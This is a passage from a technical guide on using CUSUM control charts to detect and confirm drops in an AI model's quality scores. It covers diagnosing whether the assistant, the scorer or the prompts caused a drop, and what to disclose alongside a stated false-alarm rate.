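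For the assistant, it may be better to leave the CUSUM thresholds at 10 points and check every alarm with a separate test. If this test wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, their number falls from eight a year to about 0.4, the same as with the higher thresholds, but a real drop to 86% takes about 11 days to detect and confirm instead of 16. At 3,000 prompts per test, the checks need about 23,000 prompts a year, compared with 1.46 million for the daily tests of 20 streams.

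### After an alarm

To confirm the drop, the owner should run the same test used after an alarm from a change detector, with 3,000 fresh prompts and a pass mark of 87%, and leave out the scores that set off the alarm. If the fault might come and go with server load, the owner should spread the prompts over at least a full day. The chart has to keep running afterwards because the test can miss a real drop.

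The CUSUM's last zero before the alarm gives an estimate of when the change began, but no margin of error. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) describes how to calculate a set of possible dates that contains the true one with a chosen probability, provided that the alarm came after a real change. The method works with any detection rule because it simulates how long that rule runs when nothing has changed and accounts for this in the calculation. The date is about four times as uncertain when the drop is half as large. The owner can compare the possible dates with their own software releases, the provider's announcements and the change detector's log.

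A score can fall because the assistant changed (including its system prompt and documents), because the scorer became stricter, or because the prompts became harder, if the owner draws them from current user traffic. Three comparisons with the baseline distinguish these causes.

| Cause | Old answers, scored again | Old prompts, answered again | Frozen reference model on current prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
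| Assistant got worse | Same | Lower | Same |
| Scorer became stricter | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Prompts became harder | Same | Same | Lower |

The owner should check the scorer first, because a change in it affects all three comparisons. This check requires re-scoring enough stored answers. When Li made a judge much harsher but re-scored only one of 50 stored answers for every 20 new items, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs.

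An alarm caused by harder prompts calls for a different response than one caused by a worse model. In *What Changed?*, every detector that monitored the model's errors still raised an alarm when only the inputs had changed, even after being adjusted to avoid false alarms. Retraining the model in response would have been a mistake.

Several causes can also act together. Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic that had to name a single cause for a gap between patient groups. When they introduced both a faulty model and faulty labels, it named the model in 21 of 48 runs and the labels in the other 27. The assistant's owner should therefore estimate how much each cause contributes. If the score has fallen by 5 points and the old answers now score 1 point lower, the scorer accounts for about 1 point of the drop and other causes for about 4.

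If the assistant has got worse and an earlier version is still available, the owner can roll back to it. The owner should then restart the chart with the sum at half the threshold, which is the head start described earlier. If no better version exists, the owner may accept the lower level, but should record the reason and keep the original baseline. After a false alarm, the owner resets the sum to zero and leaves the baseline and threshold unchanged.

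Franck and colleagues recommend responding to an alarm by first asking people who know the field whether someone has updated the model, conditions have changed, or new kinds of input have appeared. They advise against simply recalibrating the model and carrying on.

A record of confirmed and false alarms also tests the monitor. With 20 charts at the band edge, 14 or more false alarms in a year would be a sign that the true ARL is shorter than stated, since there would be only about a 3% chance of that many if the stated ARL were correct. If the streams are well inside their bands, even two or three false alarms would be suspicious.

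### What a stated false-alarm rate should disclose

A false-alarm rate is meaningful only for a particular monitor under particular conditions. The table lists what an owner should publish with the rate, using a single chart with a 50-day baseline as an example.

| What to disclose | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Score, scorer and schedule | Pass rate on 200 random prompts a day, with the scorer's name and version |
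| Type of guarantee and its unit | ARL of at least 938 days, or at most a 32% chance of a false alarm within a year |
| True mean at which it applies | 88%, the edge of a 2-point tolerance band |
| Baseline | 90%, estimated from 50 days; the guarantee holds for 90% of possible baselines |
| Assumptions about noise | Independent daily scores with a standard deviation of 2 points |
| Settings | Reference value of 3 points, threshold of 14.2 points |
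| Evidence | Siegmund's formula, plus the number of resampled streams and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their run lengths |
| Real history tested | Number of days, number of false alarms, and any periods left out |
| Detection | Mean delay of 15 days after a fall to 86%, with the share of injected drops caught by a stated deadline |
| Number of charts | One; for several, the combined false-alarm rate |
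| Treatment of alarms | Whether the rate counts all alarms or only confirmed ones, and how the chart restarts |
| Changes since calibration | Dates of known updates to the model, scorer and prompts |
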